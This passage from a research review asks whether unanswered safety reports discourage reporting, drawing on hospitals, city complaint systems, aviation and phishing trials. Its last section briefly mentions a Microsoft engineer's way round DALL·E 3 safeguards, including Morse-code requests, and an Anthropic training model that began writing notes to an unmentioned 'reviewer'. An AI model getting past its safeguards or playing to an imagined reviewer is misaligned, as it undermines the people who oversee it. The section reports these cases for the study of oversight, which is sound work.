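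Seferian and colleagues suspect that their own presence caused the fall. They visited the ward often and interviewed nurses about the machine, so nurses could tell an investigator about a problem instead of filling in a form. The interviews and reports together identified 21 causes of errors at the machine, 17 from interviews alone and one from reports alone. Nurses also seem to have regarded interruptions at the machine as a normal part of the job rather than something to report. A manager who looked only at the number of reports would have concluded that the method had failed, but the ward had learned more about its problem than before and had acted on it by putting a "quiet zone" sign on the machine and postponing non-urgent calls from families during the morning medication round.

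This test gives little evidence about feedback on outcomes, since nurses received the written account only at the end of the process and had probably filed most of the 41 reports by then. During the test, they did hear that the team had received and appreciated their reports, but this did not raise the number of reports.

*Comparing the Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Berdahl, Henreid and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for the full trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 20 nursing units to either the new method or the hospital's usual system. Besides reports and nurses' attitudes, the team is measuring how often medication errors and harms occur, which should help it tell a fall in events from a fall in willingness to report them. The trial will have two limits whatever the result. The usual system already sends feedback to ward leaders and expects them to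 pass it on, so the trial compares more feedback with less, rather than with none. Seferian and colleagues also accept that it will be hard to tell which part of the method matters most.

### Weekly messages in Kampala

Buntaine and colleagues ran the trial behind the decision model with the Kampala city government. Private contractors were supposed to provide a collection point within 500 meters of every household but had almost entirely failed to do so, and the city did not know where they were skipping work.

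In November 2015 the researchers signed up 1,034 residents and sent them 17 text messages over seven weeks, asking about topics such as collection schedules and the location of waste piles. During this first phase, they didn't tell residents what the city had done with the answers. They then made no contact for nearly six months. In June 2016 they recruited another 1,905 people and sent both groups 15 prompts over the next eight weeks. Answering cost nothing, and everybody could win about $10 of phone credit in a weekly lottery.

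This time the researchers randomly assigned whole neighborhoods, called zones, to get replies or not. At the end of each week, people in the zones with replies received two to five extra texts saying that the city's waste unit had received their answers and used them to draw up action plans. Some weeks the texts also gave the number of reports that the person and the zone had sent. People could put questions to a call center, and after a month a staff member phoned each of them. The city also drew up a weekly plan for each of these zones, listing the problems, the tasks and who was responsible. People in the other zones got no replies, and by agreement the researchers withheld their reports until the eight weeks were over, so the city could not act on them.

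| | Zones without replies | Zones with replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 recruits who sent at least one report | 17.5% | 26.7% |
| 2015 recruits, reports per person | about 0.9 | about 1.6 |
| 2015 recruits, reports per person in the last two weeks | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 2016 recruits who sent at least one report | 34.4% | 38.8% |

In the published article, replies had no clear effect among the 2016 recruits, either on the total number of reports or on reports in the last two weeks. Buntaine and colleagues had estimated in their working paper that replies increased reports in those two weeks by 32% among these recruits and by 123% among the 2015 recruits. The published estimate for the 2015 recruits is 78%. The article's total of valid reports is also lower, 5,593 instead of 6,166, so the researchers probably became stricter about which texts to accept.

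Even the 78% amounts to only about five extra reports per 100 people. The prompts in the last two weeks asked people to describe a problem and say where it was, which takes more effort than answering a simple question. Few people in either group did so.

The 2015 recruits are the closest these trials come to people with reporting fatigue, because they had received questions for seven weeks without learning what came of their answers. In the zones without replies, half as many of the 2015 recruits as of the new recruits took part in 2016. Fatigue may explain some of that gap, but people may also have changed phones or lost interest over six months, and they were not randomly assigned to a recruitment year.

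A lottery decided who got replies, and the replies brought about nine in every 100 of the 2015 recruits back into reporting. According to the working paper, they increased reporting among both the people who had kept reporting in 2015 and those who had stopped. The replies reached those who had stopped because the researchers messaged everyone in the reply zones. Otherwise, these people might never have learned that the city had begun to respond. Pinder and Harlos thought only something large and public would move employees who had given up. In Kampala, texts and a phone call got a few people to report again, although 73% of the 2015 recruits in the reply zones still sent nothing.

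### What did the messages change?

The replies combined texts, phone calls and clean-ups, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. To check whether the extra texts had worked as reminders, Buntaine and colleagues left out every report that arrived after the weekly replies went out, and the results barely changed. Leaving out reports from the days after the phone call weakened the effect somewhat but did not remove it. People who learned that their zone had sent many reports reacted no differently from people who learned that it had sent few, so the replies probably did not work through social pressure.

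Another possibility is that the city neglected the zones without replies and concentrated on the others. The researchers could not rule this out, but they argue that worse service would have led residents to complain more, which would make the measured effect too small.

A follow-up survey did not support the explanation they favor, that replies raise people's expectation of a response. Five weeks after the trial, they surveyed 1,584 participants. People from the zones with replies did not rate the city as more responsive, trust the government more or feel more satisfied with waste services. They were also no more willing to help test a reporting system for other services. If replies had worked by convincing people that the city responds, some of that belief should have remained. It may have faded by then, or the survey questions may have been too general to detect it. The replies could also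 have worked through habit or courtesy, which the model leaves out.

Replies also brought in worse reports. The largest proportional increase was in texts that the researchers had to discard, and more of the rest needed correcting by hand. A safety office that starts replying should expect more work sorting reports as well as answering them.

The same trial tested recognition. Some recruits had been nominated by a neighbor or a local council chair, and some expected the chair to announce their names at a public meeting. None of this clearly increased reporting, though only 38% of the chairs the researchers could reach had made the announcement.

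### Repairs in Buenos Aires

Buenos Aires had far more complaints about broken sidewalks than money to deal with them. For *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) persuaded the city to pay for extra repairs and took 1,096 unresolved complaints, each from a different person and none on neighboring blocks. A lottery selected 509 of them for repair between September 2015 and January 2016, and crews completed 91% of those repairs. The other 587 complaints had to wait.

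In the month after repairs began, complaints about other problems on the same and adjoining blocks rose by about 20%. Trucco estimates that repairing all 1,096 sidewalks would have raised complaints in the area from 2,383 to 2,922, or about one extra complaint for every two repairs. The increase was mostly in complaints about sidewalks and trees, the services with the most unmet requests. The increase lasted about a month, and complaints did not fall below their usual level afterwards, so people were not just complaining earlier than they otherwise would have.

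Most of this rise came from residents who had filed no complaints since at least January 2013. The original complainants did not contribute to it and came back only to report faults in the new repair.

This result is awkward for reporting fatigue, since the idea is that a response keeps the same person reporting. The resident may have had only one broken sidewalk to complain about. Delay may also explain the result, because complaints had been open for an average of 270 days when the repairs came, and a resident who has waited that long may not give the city much credit for the repair.

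The neighbors' behavior fits the theory more easily. Goglia argued that employees who see a colleague's report ignored will stop reporting too, and in Buenos Aires people who saw a problem fixed started to report. Some neighbors may have left reporting to others, as the Kampala researchers had feared, but not enough to outweigh the encouragement on these blocks.

Trucco offers three reasons to think that the repairs changed what residents expected of the city and did not simply remind them of other broken things:

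- The effect was smaller where the complaint had waited longer, and where it had waited more than eight months Trucco could no longer detect one with confidence.
- Gas, water and electricity companies also dig up sidewalks, and their work had no effect on complaints.
- In older city records covering 22,315 blocks, complaints rose after repairs that residents had asked for, but not after repairs that officials had started themselves.

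The evidence on waiting is weaker than it looks. The lottery decided only when a repair took place within those few months, but the complaints dated back as far as January 2014, and old complaints may differ from recent ones in other ways. The older records did not come from a lottery. It is also unclear how a passer-by would know who had asked for a repair, unless neighbors talk to each other.

### A fixed pothole and a second report

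FixMyStreet is a British website, run by the charity mySociety, that forwards residents' reports of problems such as potholes and broken streetlights to the local council. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto analyzed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people filed between 2007 and 2013. At least half of them reported only once. The researchers examined whether people were more likely to report again if their first problem was fixed.

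Of the people whose first report somebody marked as fixed, 24.1% reported again, compared with 13.6% of the rest. Residents themselves had marked about 80% of the fixes, though, and someone who returns to the website to do that is already keener than most. Sjoberg and colleagues therefore excluded everyone who had marked their own first report as fixed. They counted a fix only if the council or another user had marked it within 35 days, and counted further reports only from day 35 to the end of the year. They also allowed for the date, the council and whether the person had attached a photograph.

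On this stricter comparison, 18.2% of people whose problem was fixed reported again, compared with 11.6% of people whose problem was not, a relative difference of 57%. The comparison includes far fewer people than one would expect from the headline number, because only 3,655 first reports had a fix that somebody else had marked in time.

The fixes were not randomly assigned. Councils may respond faster to people who write clear reports, and those people may report more anyway. Attaching a photograph takes extra effort, so it is a rough sign of commitment. Having the problem fixed mattered more than attaching a photograph for whether people reported a second time, but the photograph mattered more for the total number of reports over the year. A good first experience may get people to come back once, while how much they report in the long run may depend more on what they are like.

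The website also emails people when somebody else marks their problem as fixed, so residents in this comparison were told about the fix and had the chance to see it.

### How to refuse

In *Public Crowdsourcing*, Schmidthuber, Hilgers and Randhawa studied seven years of residents' online requests to their government to see what happened after a refusal. They started from attribution theory, a psychological theory that people explain events by asking who or what caused them, whether the cause will last, and whether anybody could have changed the outcome.

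Residents took part less afterwards if the reply attributed the refusal to lasting causes beyond anyone's control. They also took part less if the cause lay with the local government itself.

In the heparin case, a reply that the hospital has always stocked both strengths on every ward would probably discourage the nurse more than a reply that the supplier cannot deliver a different label until May. The supplier delay is temporary and someone can act on it, so the nurse has reason to write again in June.

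This finding compares refusals only with other refusals, so it does not show whether a refusal is better than silence. The research on crowdsourced ideas described earlier suggests that it is. The government also did not assign reasons at random, and residents who ask for something permanently impossible may be less likely to come back whatever reason they are given. A hospital should give the true reason even if a temporary one would be better received, but it can check whether a reason that sounds permanent really is.

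### From sidewalks to safety reports

Residents who report a pothole have little to fear, and in Kampala the city did not learn who they were. When replies or repairs increased their reports, the most likely reason is that reporting seemed more worthwhile, not safer. These effects are harder to separate in hospitals, where a friendly reply could make reporting seem both more worthwhile and safer. The city studies also provide no evidence about staff who are too afraid to file a first report.

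Replies could also matter less to professionals than to residents, because a nurse's sense of duty may outlast a long silence. Kampala's residents had no such duty, and most ignored the prompts whether or not anybody replied. But silence could discourage nurses more over time, since a nurse may spend 20 years on the same wards and hear about colleagues' disappointments, while a resident deals with the waste department only now and then. No trial lasted long enough to test this. Buntaine and colleagues counted reports for eight weeks, Trucco mainly for a month or two after the repairs began, and Sjoberg and colleagues for a year.

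Prompting also makes a difference. In Kampala everybody received the same 15 questions, so the researchers could measure willingness to report without knowing how many waste piles there were. Safety reports are mostly spontaneous. A nurse has to notice that a pump alarm didn't sound, recognize this as reportable and remember it at the end of the shift. A reply to the last report helps only with the next step, deciding whether to report. The rises in Buenos Aires and on FixMyStreet are closer to what a hospital could expect, because nobody asked those residents to report.

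A safety office with a long queue most needs to know whether a message or a repair keeps people reporting, and no study has tested this by random assignment. Buntaine and colleagues expected people to need both. The Buenos Aires results partly contradict this, since neighbors responded to repairs that they had only seen. But many hospital repairs are less visible than a new sidewalk, so messages probably matter more in hospitals.

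The evidence that replies increase reporting is much weaker when nothing is repaired. In every city study that found more reporting, someone had fixed a problem or at least said so on a public website. None of these researchers tested what happens when a hospital thanks every reporter within a day but leaves the reported hazard in place.

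## Reporting systems over time, and accidents that followed unanswered reports

The trials of replies lasted weeks or months, too short to show whether people who keep reporting for years tire of getting no response. Aviation has a much longer record. NASA has collected safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics since April 1976.

### What NASA sends back

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the agency's Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a near miss that only one airline heard about. In the autumn of 1974, a crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. Their company told its own pilots. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.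 The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for a national reporting system and asked NASA to run it because NASA does not investigate or punish pilots.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles a report. Two analysts read it within five working days and decide how much attention it needs. One may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then sends back the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and a date stamp. It removes everything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original.

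NASA keeps no record of who wrote a report, so it cannot tell the reporter later what came of it. In Benn and colleagues' terms, reporters get an acknowledgement (mode A) and everyone gets general information (mode C), but nobody gets news of their own case (mode D). The general information is unusually good. NASA has published a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*, since 1979, and it had more than 741,800 views in 2023.

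NASA can't fix reported problems itself, but it sends alerts to organizations that can. After one alert in 2023, a representative of Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a patch of pavement for a taxiway. The pilot who had reported the problem could learn of the airport's response only by chance or by noticing the new paint.

From 2014 to 2023 NASA received 928,282 reports and sent 1,556 alerts, or about one for every 600 reports. Several reports can contribute to one alert, and a report can be useful in a study without prompting an alert. But a pilot who judged NASA only by its alerts would estimate the chance of a response as far below the level at which the nurse in the decision model gives up.

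Yet people kept reporting:

| Period | Average reports a month |
|---|---|
| First years of the program | about 400 |
| 2014 | 7,508 |
| 2019 | 8,990 |
| 2020 | 5,471 |
| 2023 | 8,841 |
| First half of 2025 | about 11,000 |

The last figure comes from the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The only large fall in recent years was in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. NASA called the surge in 2023 a sign of "a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

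### Why pilots might report without expecting an answer

NASA's system offers reporters protection from some FAA penalties, a benefit unrelated to feedback. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within 10 days, the FAA may still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The pilot has to prove that the report was on time, and the strip NASA returns serves as proof.

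The strip, the one reply that every reporter receives, therefore also helps protect them from penalties. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude has a good reason to file even if convinced that nobody will read the report. In the decision model, this protection works like a sense of duty, because it adds a fixed benefit that doesn't depend on a response. Pilots could be reporting steadily to NASA because the newsletters and alerts satisfy them or because they want the strip, and the totals would look the same either way.

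The totals also don't show whether the same pilots keep reporting. Some may stop after a few years while new ones take their place. Airlines' own reporting programs send NASA copies of the reports they receive, so NASA's total can rise when an airline starts a program, even if pilots are no more willing to write to NASA.

A better test would count only reports about hazards the reporter was not to blame for, such as a confusing chart or a broken light, because these reporters have no penalty to avoid. If their reports held steady relative to the amount of flying while NASA told them nothing, that would be good evidence against reporting fatigue.

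### Programs with a review committee

In an Aviation Safety Action Program, the airline itself receives the reports. In 2022, 62 of the 94 large US carriers had one, according to the FAA (2022). The FAA's guidance, *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), describes a committee with one member from management, one from the employees' union or group, and one FAA inspector. All three must agree on whether to accept a report and what to recommend. The FAA takes no action over violations in accepted reports, but the committee normally rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood.

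These programs are much better equipped than NASA to reply, because they know who filed each report and can investigate it. The committee sends any recommendation to the head of the relevant department, who may carry it out, change it or decline it. If the company declines, the program's manager must record the reason in the database. But the guidance relies partly on employees to ask the manager about the status of their reports, so a mechanic who doesn't ask may never see the reason.

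Reporting through these programs grew fast at first. AviationPros' *Looking for the Big ASAP Success Story* gives a total of about 220,000 reports for the four years from October 2008, with reporting rising 20% a year. More airlines and groups of workers may have joined during that time, so these figures do not show how long any one group kept reporting.

Air traffic controllers are a more useful comparison because they were already reporting to NASA before they got their own program. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, reports that controllers never sent NASA more than 1,689 reports a year from 2001 to 2011, and that their own program took in 8,474 in 2010, its first full year, five times that maximum. Direct reports to NASA fell to 56 in 2011.

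The new program had local committees that investigated and resolved reports, whereas Linda Connell, who then directed NASA's system, said that her staff stayed away from corrective action and follow-up. Controllers got a new labor agreement and different rules on confidentiality and punishment at the same time, so either the follow-up or the new protections could have produced most of the increase.

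Managers of some programs have had to guess why reports fell. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's shared program for smaller operators, mostly charter companies, fell 30%, from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation suggested that winter weather had raised the early figures and that members were flying more safely, but it acknowledged that fewer people might be taking part. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation calls the year-to-year decline an encouraging sign and promises to monitor reporting in case "Reporting Fatigue" is a factor.

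NASA considered an increase in reports a good sign, while the foundation considered a decrease one. Both may be right, but neither had an independent count of events to check its interpretation against.

### Fifteen months of phishing reports

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, did have such a count because they and their partner company controlled most of the events. Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The company employs more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. From July 2019 to October 2020, it sent eight imitation phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. It also added a button to their email program for reporting suspicious emails.

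Over the 15 months, 4,260 of these employees (29%) reported at least one email. Together they reported 11,035 of the 117,864 imitations, or 9.4%, along with 3,366 other messages. The share of imitations that employees reported each day stayed roughly constant, and Lain and colleagues concluded there was no significant "reporting fatigue". This is stronger evidence than a steady total from NASA because the number of imitations was known, so a constant share means that the workforce as a whole did not become less willing to report.

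It is weaker evidence about individuals. About 90% of those who reported anything sent six reports or fewer, and the average was 3.4 in 15 months. Some employees could have stopped after two or three reports while others started, leaving the overall share level. Reporting also took one click, and in the decision model, someone who can report that easily keeps going through many more unanswered reports than a nurse who has to fill in a twenty-minute form.

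Lain and colleagues also varied the replies. The company told half of the employees, chosen at random, the result of every report. It told the other half only when the email they had reported turned out to be harmless, so those who correctly reported a phishing email heard nothing.

Employees who received confirmation that they had caught a phishing email later sent more reports than those who did not. The researchers took this as support for the idea that positive feedback encourages reporting. But they compared 2,046 people who had received at least one confirmation with 2,201 who had received none, instead of comparing the two random halves. The group without confirmations therefore included people from the first half who had reported only harmless emails. Someone who reports six emails is more likely to catch a real phishing email than someone who reports one, so frequent reporters were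 more likely to end up in the group with confirmations.

The bias is probably modest. Replies came only after a first report, so the two random halves should each have contained about 2,124 reporters, which means the researchers moved only about 80 people. If each of those people had sent one report, moving them would widen the gap between the groups by about 0.2 reports per person. Lain and colleagues give the statistical significance of the gap but not its size, so it is unclear how much would remain without the bias.

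Reporting did not visibly collapse when the company gave no response to half of its successful reporters. However, the researchers published the trend over time only for everyone combined, so steady reporting by those who got responses could hide a gradual decline among those who didn't.

### Boeing's Speak Up channel

Boeing gave many of its employees reason to expect that their safety reports would get no response and that they would be punished for making them. After two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety management. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

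Boeing set up a reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019. The panel found that the company did not consistently tell people the outcome of their reports. Employees were confused about which of several systems to use, and many distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity. The manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion could also investigate that employee's report, which made some employees hesitate to report for fear of retaliation.

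Most employees preferred to raise concerns directly with their manager. The panel could not confirm that anybody systematically recorded or resolved those concerns, so a hazard could be forgotten after the conversation. Employees in every kind of job also doubted that the new safety program would last, and the panel warned that missing or late feedback put its future at risk. It recommended that employees who report concerns get timely updates on the progress and outcome of investigations, and that investigators be independent of those employees' managers. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) accepts all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

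Reports to Speak Up then rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024 and nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025). Boeing publishes percentages without counts, but for every 100 reports in 2023 there would have been 320 in 2024 and a little under 400 in 2025.

Over this time the company let reporters follow their cases in real time on a private dashboard and stopped assigning reports to the reporter's direct manager. The dashboard addresses the company's silence and the new rule addresses reporters' fear, so it is impossible to tell from the increase which mattered more. In 2024 Boeing also trained nearly 160,000 employees to identify and report hazards.

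The timing suggests that neither change started the rise. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737-9 in flight. According to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024), submissions in the first two months of that year were more than 500% higher than a year earlier. Boeing attributed the increase to its efforts to encourage reporting. The expert panel did not publish its report until the end of February.

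A rough calculation suggests that the early surge did not last. If the 100 reports in 2023 were spread evenly over the year, about 17 came in January and February. Six times that is about 100 reports in the first two months of 2024, or 50 a month, which leaves 220 for the other ten months, or 22 a month. Reporting would then have fallen by more than half after February but stayed well above the 2023 average of eight a month. If January and February 2023 were unusually quiet, the drop would be smaller or may not have happened.

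Some of the increase may come from employees who used to tell a manager and now use Speak Up because the company keeps urging them to. That would be an improvement, since a report in the system is harder to lose, but it wouldn't mean that more people were reporting.

### A fall overnight

Fear can reduce reporting much faster than a lack of response can. In *Inconvenient truths*, Whittingham, chief executive of the UK Flight Safety Committee, recalls a regional airline where safety reports fell tenfold almost overnight after it began consulting staff about redundancies.

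The speed of the drop in reports suggests fear. The airline presumably did not change how it answered reports that week, and people who stop reporting because nobody answers should do so gradually, as each loses patience. Redundancy plans change the risk of reporting for everyone on the same day, since a pilot who admits an error may expect it to count when the company chooses whom to dismiss. This agrees with what British pilots without secure jobs told interviewers.

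Another explanation is that employees stopped caring about the airline's future, so a response was worth less to them. In the decision model, this would lower v instead of raising f. Whittingham doesn't name the airline and gives no figures beyond the tenfold fall, so readers can't check which explanation is right.

He also reports that some regulators and operators saw fewer reports during the pandemic, even after allowing for the smaller number of flights. Anecdotally, the reason was again concern about jobs. An organization whose reports are falling could therefore start by checking how quickly they fell and what happened at the time. A sudden drop after an announcement calls for reassurance about jobs and discipline, and faster replies would do little for people who are afraid to file.

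### More reports than readers

Encouraging people to report can make the replies worse if there aren't more staff to read the reports. Connell told InvestigateWest that NASA's system was setting records for volume but had been "flat-funded since 1997". About 10 part-time experts read every report within three days. If there were still ten in 2023, when 408 reports arrived per working day, and two experts read each report, each expert would have had to read about 80 a day. That would have left time to sort reports and spot urgent hazards, but hardly any to phone reporters.

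Suppose a hospital's safety office can respond to 100 reports a month, and all the staff resemble the nurse who keeps filing as long as about one report in three gets a response. At 200 reports a month, half get a response. The hospital then runs a campaign that doubles reporting to 400, so only a quarter get a response. Under the decision model, some staff then stop filing, until reports fall to about 300 a month and one in three gets a response.

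Reporting would settle at 300 a month, a number set by the office's own capacity to respond. By then the office would have lost half of the extra reports that the campaign brought in because too many reports went unanswered, but it could easily take the steady number as a sign that its reporters were content. If it had hired enough people before the campaign to respond to 35 more reports a month, it could have kept all 400. Real staff differ in their patience and do not learn the exact response rate, so the adjustment would be slower and messier, but a long period of steady reporting does not rule out some fatigue.

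Automation can ease the bottleneck. In the phishing study, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. Software analyzed each one and could send the reporter a verdict, and the IT staff decided only 689 cases, about 1.5 a day. They overturned the software's verdict 50 times. The company could answer everyone promptly because an email is fairly easy to test. Comparable software could not find out why two heparin vials were in the same drawer, because someone has to investigate that on the ward.

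Automation can make the queue of reports longer when software finds problems but people have to fix them. A program that searches code for security flaws could send the code's maintainers far more reports than they have time to check. A programmer who finds a flaw by hand could become discouraged if the report goes unanswered because hundreds of machine-found reports are already waiting, especially if the maintainer handles all reports in order of arrival.

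### Controllers' warnings before the Washington collision

Accident inquiries often find earlier warnings that nobody acted on. People cite these cases as proof that leaving reports unanswered is dangerous, but whether it also makes people report less is a separate question.

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet that was about to land collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying a route that passed close beneath the approach to one of the runways.

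A few weeks later, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, published a count of close encounters near the airport. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

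Controllers in the airport's tower had warned of the danger years before the collision. Among other things, they had asked the FAA to mark trouble spots on helicopter pilots' charts, but it had not done so. In January 2026 the board placed much of the blame on the FAA for putting a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, not regularly reviewing the routes or the data it held, and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board also criticized the system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

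This is a clear case of harm after inaction, but it is poor evidence of reporting fatigue because the controllers did not stop speaking up. They made proposals, the FAA did not adopt them, and the hazard remained. It is also not clear that more reports would have saved anyone, since the agency already held the data from which investigators counted thousands of close encounters.

A researcher could look for fatigue in the same data by checking what share of the 85 closest encounters, or of a larger set from earlier years, a pilot or controller reported at the time. If reporting fatigue had set in, that share should have fallen as the warnings went unheeded. But a decline could also mean that people had come to regard close passes as normal after so many of them, rather than that they stopped reporting because nothing changed.

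### The nurse at Stafford Hospital

Robert Francis, a senior lawyer, led the Mid Staffordshire public inquiry into the terrible care that patients received at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands between 2005 and 2009. He concluded in his 2013 report that the board of the NHS trust that ran the hospital had not listened enough to patients and staff or made sure that managers corrected the problems they raised.

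Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, had filed close to a hundred incident reports about conditions there. Conditions did not improve, and colleagues threatened her. She left in 2008.

Donnelly kept reporting, contrary to what reporting fatigue predicts. If all hundred reports had gone unanswered, a nurse who started with the beliefs in the decision model would have put the chance of a response to the next one at about 2%. That report would have been worth filing for its results alone only if its potential benefit was more than 50 times as great as the trouble of writing it. Donnelly presumably reported because she thought she had to, whatever the trust did. Someone like that keeps reporting long after the lack of response has made the work miserable.

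Donnelly's story cannot show how her colleagues behaved. Inquiries hear from people who kept complaining, because they have a paper trail and something to tell. A nurse who filed two reports in 2005, heard nothing and gave up would leave an inquiry very little to find. Cases like hers will therefore make staff look more persistent than they are.

Even if records showed that other nurses had stopped reporting, it would be hard to establish why. They could see both that Donnelly's reports changed nothing and how colleagues treated her. To separate the two influences, an investigator would need the dates of each nurse's reports, the threats and any replies, and would have to ask the nurses who stopped why.

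## What AI companies have done with reports about model behavior

A model-behavior report is a safety report about what an AI model did or said, rather than what a person or company did. Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported that the company's image generator could respond to a request for a car accident with a picture of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of the car. He could check whether the problem was still there, but he had great trouble finding out what anyone planned to do about it.

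### Who reports, and to whom

| Who notices | How they tell the company |
|---|---|
| Staff | A manager, a security incident form, a shared email address, a post on the internal network |
| Testers who try out a model before release | Their verdict on the model |
| Data annotators, who label a model's output so that it can learn from the labels | A flag in the company's software, a manager |
| Outside researchers | A form on the company's website, or publication |
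| Users | A thumbs-down, a feedback command, a complaint on social media |

The company knows who its staff and testers are, so it could reply to each of them. But no company could write to every user who clicks a thumbs-down. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025.

Software also reports on models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes monitors that flag faulty training exercises for a person to judge. It found that by spring 2026 faults were turning up faster than staff could deal with them, and that reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms. Unlike software, a person might get discouraged when a reviewer dismisses a correct warning.

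### Why these reports are hard to close

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so a fault may appear once and then not again for days. If it appears in 1% of answers, an engineer who repeats the request 50 times will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Reducing the chance of missing it to 5% takes about 300 attempts. The engineer may also be testing under the wrong conditions. One fault in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

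Developers often can't trace a model's habit to one place, and there may be no single person or line of code to blame. When OpenAI's GPT-4o model began flattering users, the company suspected several changes that had each seemed to be an improvement when tested alone.

A fix may also have to wait for the next training run. Until then, a company can return to an older version, filter the output, or change the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the model. A filter or a new instruction is quick but can leave the underlying behavior in place. Faults are easier to remove when someone spots them during training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw that a model in training had started writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, so it went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training exercises. A person who reports a fault after release could wait months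 for a fix and, as in the decision model, treat the wait as a lack of response unless someone writes to them in the meantime.

The need for secrecy limits what a company can write back. An explanation of how a filter failed may help someone else get around it, and a full transcript may expose another party's computer systems. Many products also run on another company's model, so the company that receives the report may be unable to fix the problem.

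None of this prevents an honest closure. For the picture of the car accident, a company could truthfully send any of these:

| Closure | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Reproduced and fixed | "We saw this in 40 of 1,000 pictures. Since Tuesday's update we have seen it in none." |
| Being watched | "We have added a filter and will count again in a month." |
| Not reproduced | "We tried your request 300 times and did not see it. Please send the exact wording and the date." |
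| Accepted, for this reason | "This happens about once in 5,000 pictures, and the only filter that stops it also blocks medical images." |

"Not reproduced" is the easiest reply to abuse, because a company can truthfully give it after two failed attempts or 300. The reply should therefore include the number of attempts.

### A Microsoft engineer and an image generator

While testing DALL·E 3, an OpenAI model that Microsoft used in its image generator Copilot Designer, Jones found what he considered a way around some of the model's safeguards. On December 1, 2023, he told his managers, who sent him to Microsoft's security incident system. According to GeekWire, the reply he received the same day stated that the problem did not seem to affect Microsoft's network or accounts, suggested OpenAI's website, and ended with "I am proceeding with case closure."

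Unlike most of the hospital staff in the surveys, Jones got a prompt reply with a reason. But the reason was only that the report had reached the wrong office, leaving Jones to take it elsewhere. Because the reply was prompt, a manager who tracked response times would have counted it as a success.

Jones submitted the details to OpenAI on December 9 and heard nothing. On December 14, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL·E 3. His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers wanted the letter deleted immediately and would explain why. He deleted it, and by the end of January he had still received no explanation.

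On January 30, 2024, Jones wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State. Both companies then said publicly for the first time, 60 days after his first report, that they had investigated and that his technique did not get past their filters. Jones had written in December that the technique still worked, and outsiders can't tell who was right because neither company described its tests.

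By then Jones was also reporting a broader problem, harmful pictures that appeared in response to innocent requests. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes sexualized women unprompted. An honest reply would have said that the problem was accepted and why, but Jones's letters mention no such reply. In his letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones (2024) wrote that reports to the company's Office of Responsible AI went to an email address that reached five employees. Reporters got no tracking number, and he knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports to the product's team. Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's thorough system for handling cybersecurity threats.

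In February, Jones posted his concerns on an internal channel, where they received more than 70,000 views. In March, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes Microsoft's response that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels", at least two of which Jones had used.

After Shane Jones went to the regulator, Microsoft blocked some of the requests he had complained about, including one for images of teenagers with assault rifles, but the tool still produced images of violent car crashes, according to The Decoder (2024). Microsoft never withdrew the product. *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, reports that OpenAI eventually met with him and later thanked him publicly for reporting that requests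 in Morse code got past another safeguard. Jones still works at Microsoft and tests AI products in his spare time.

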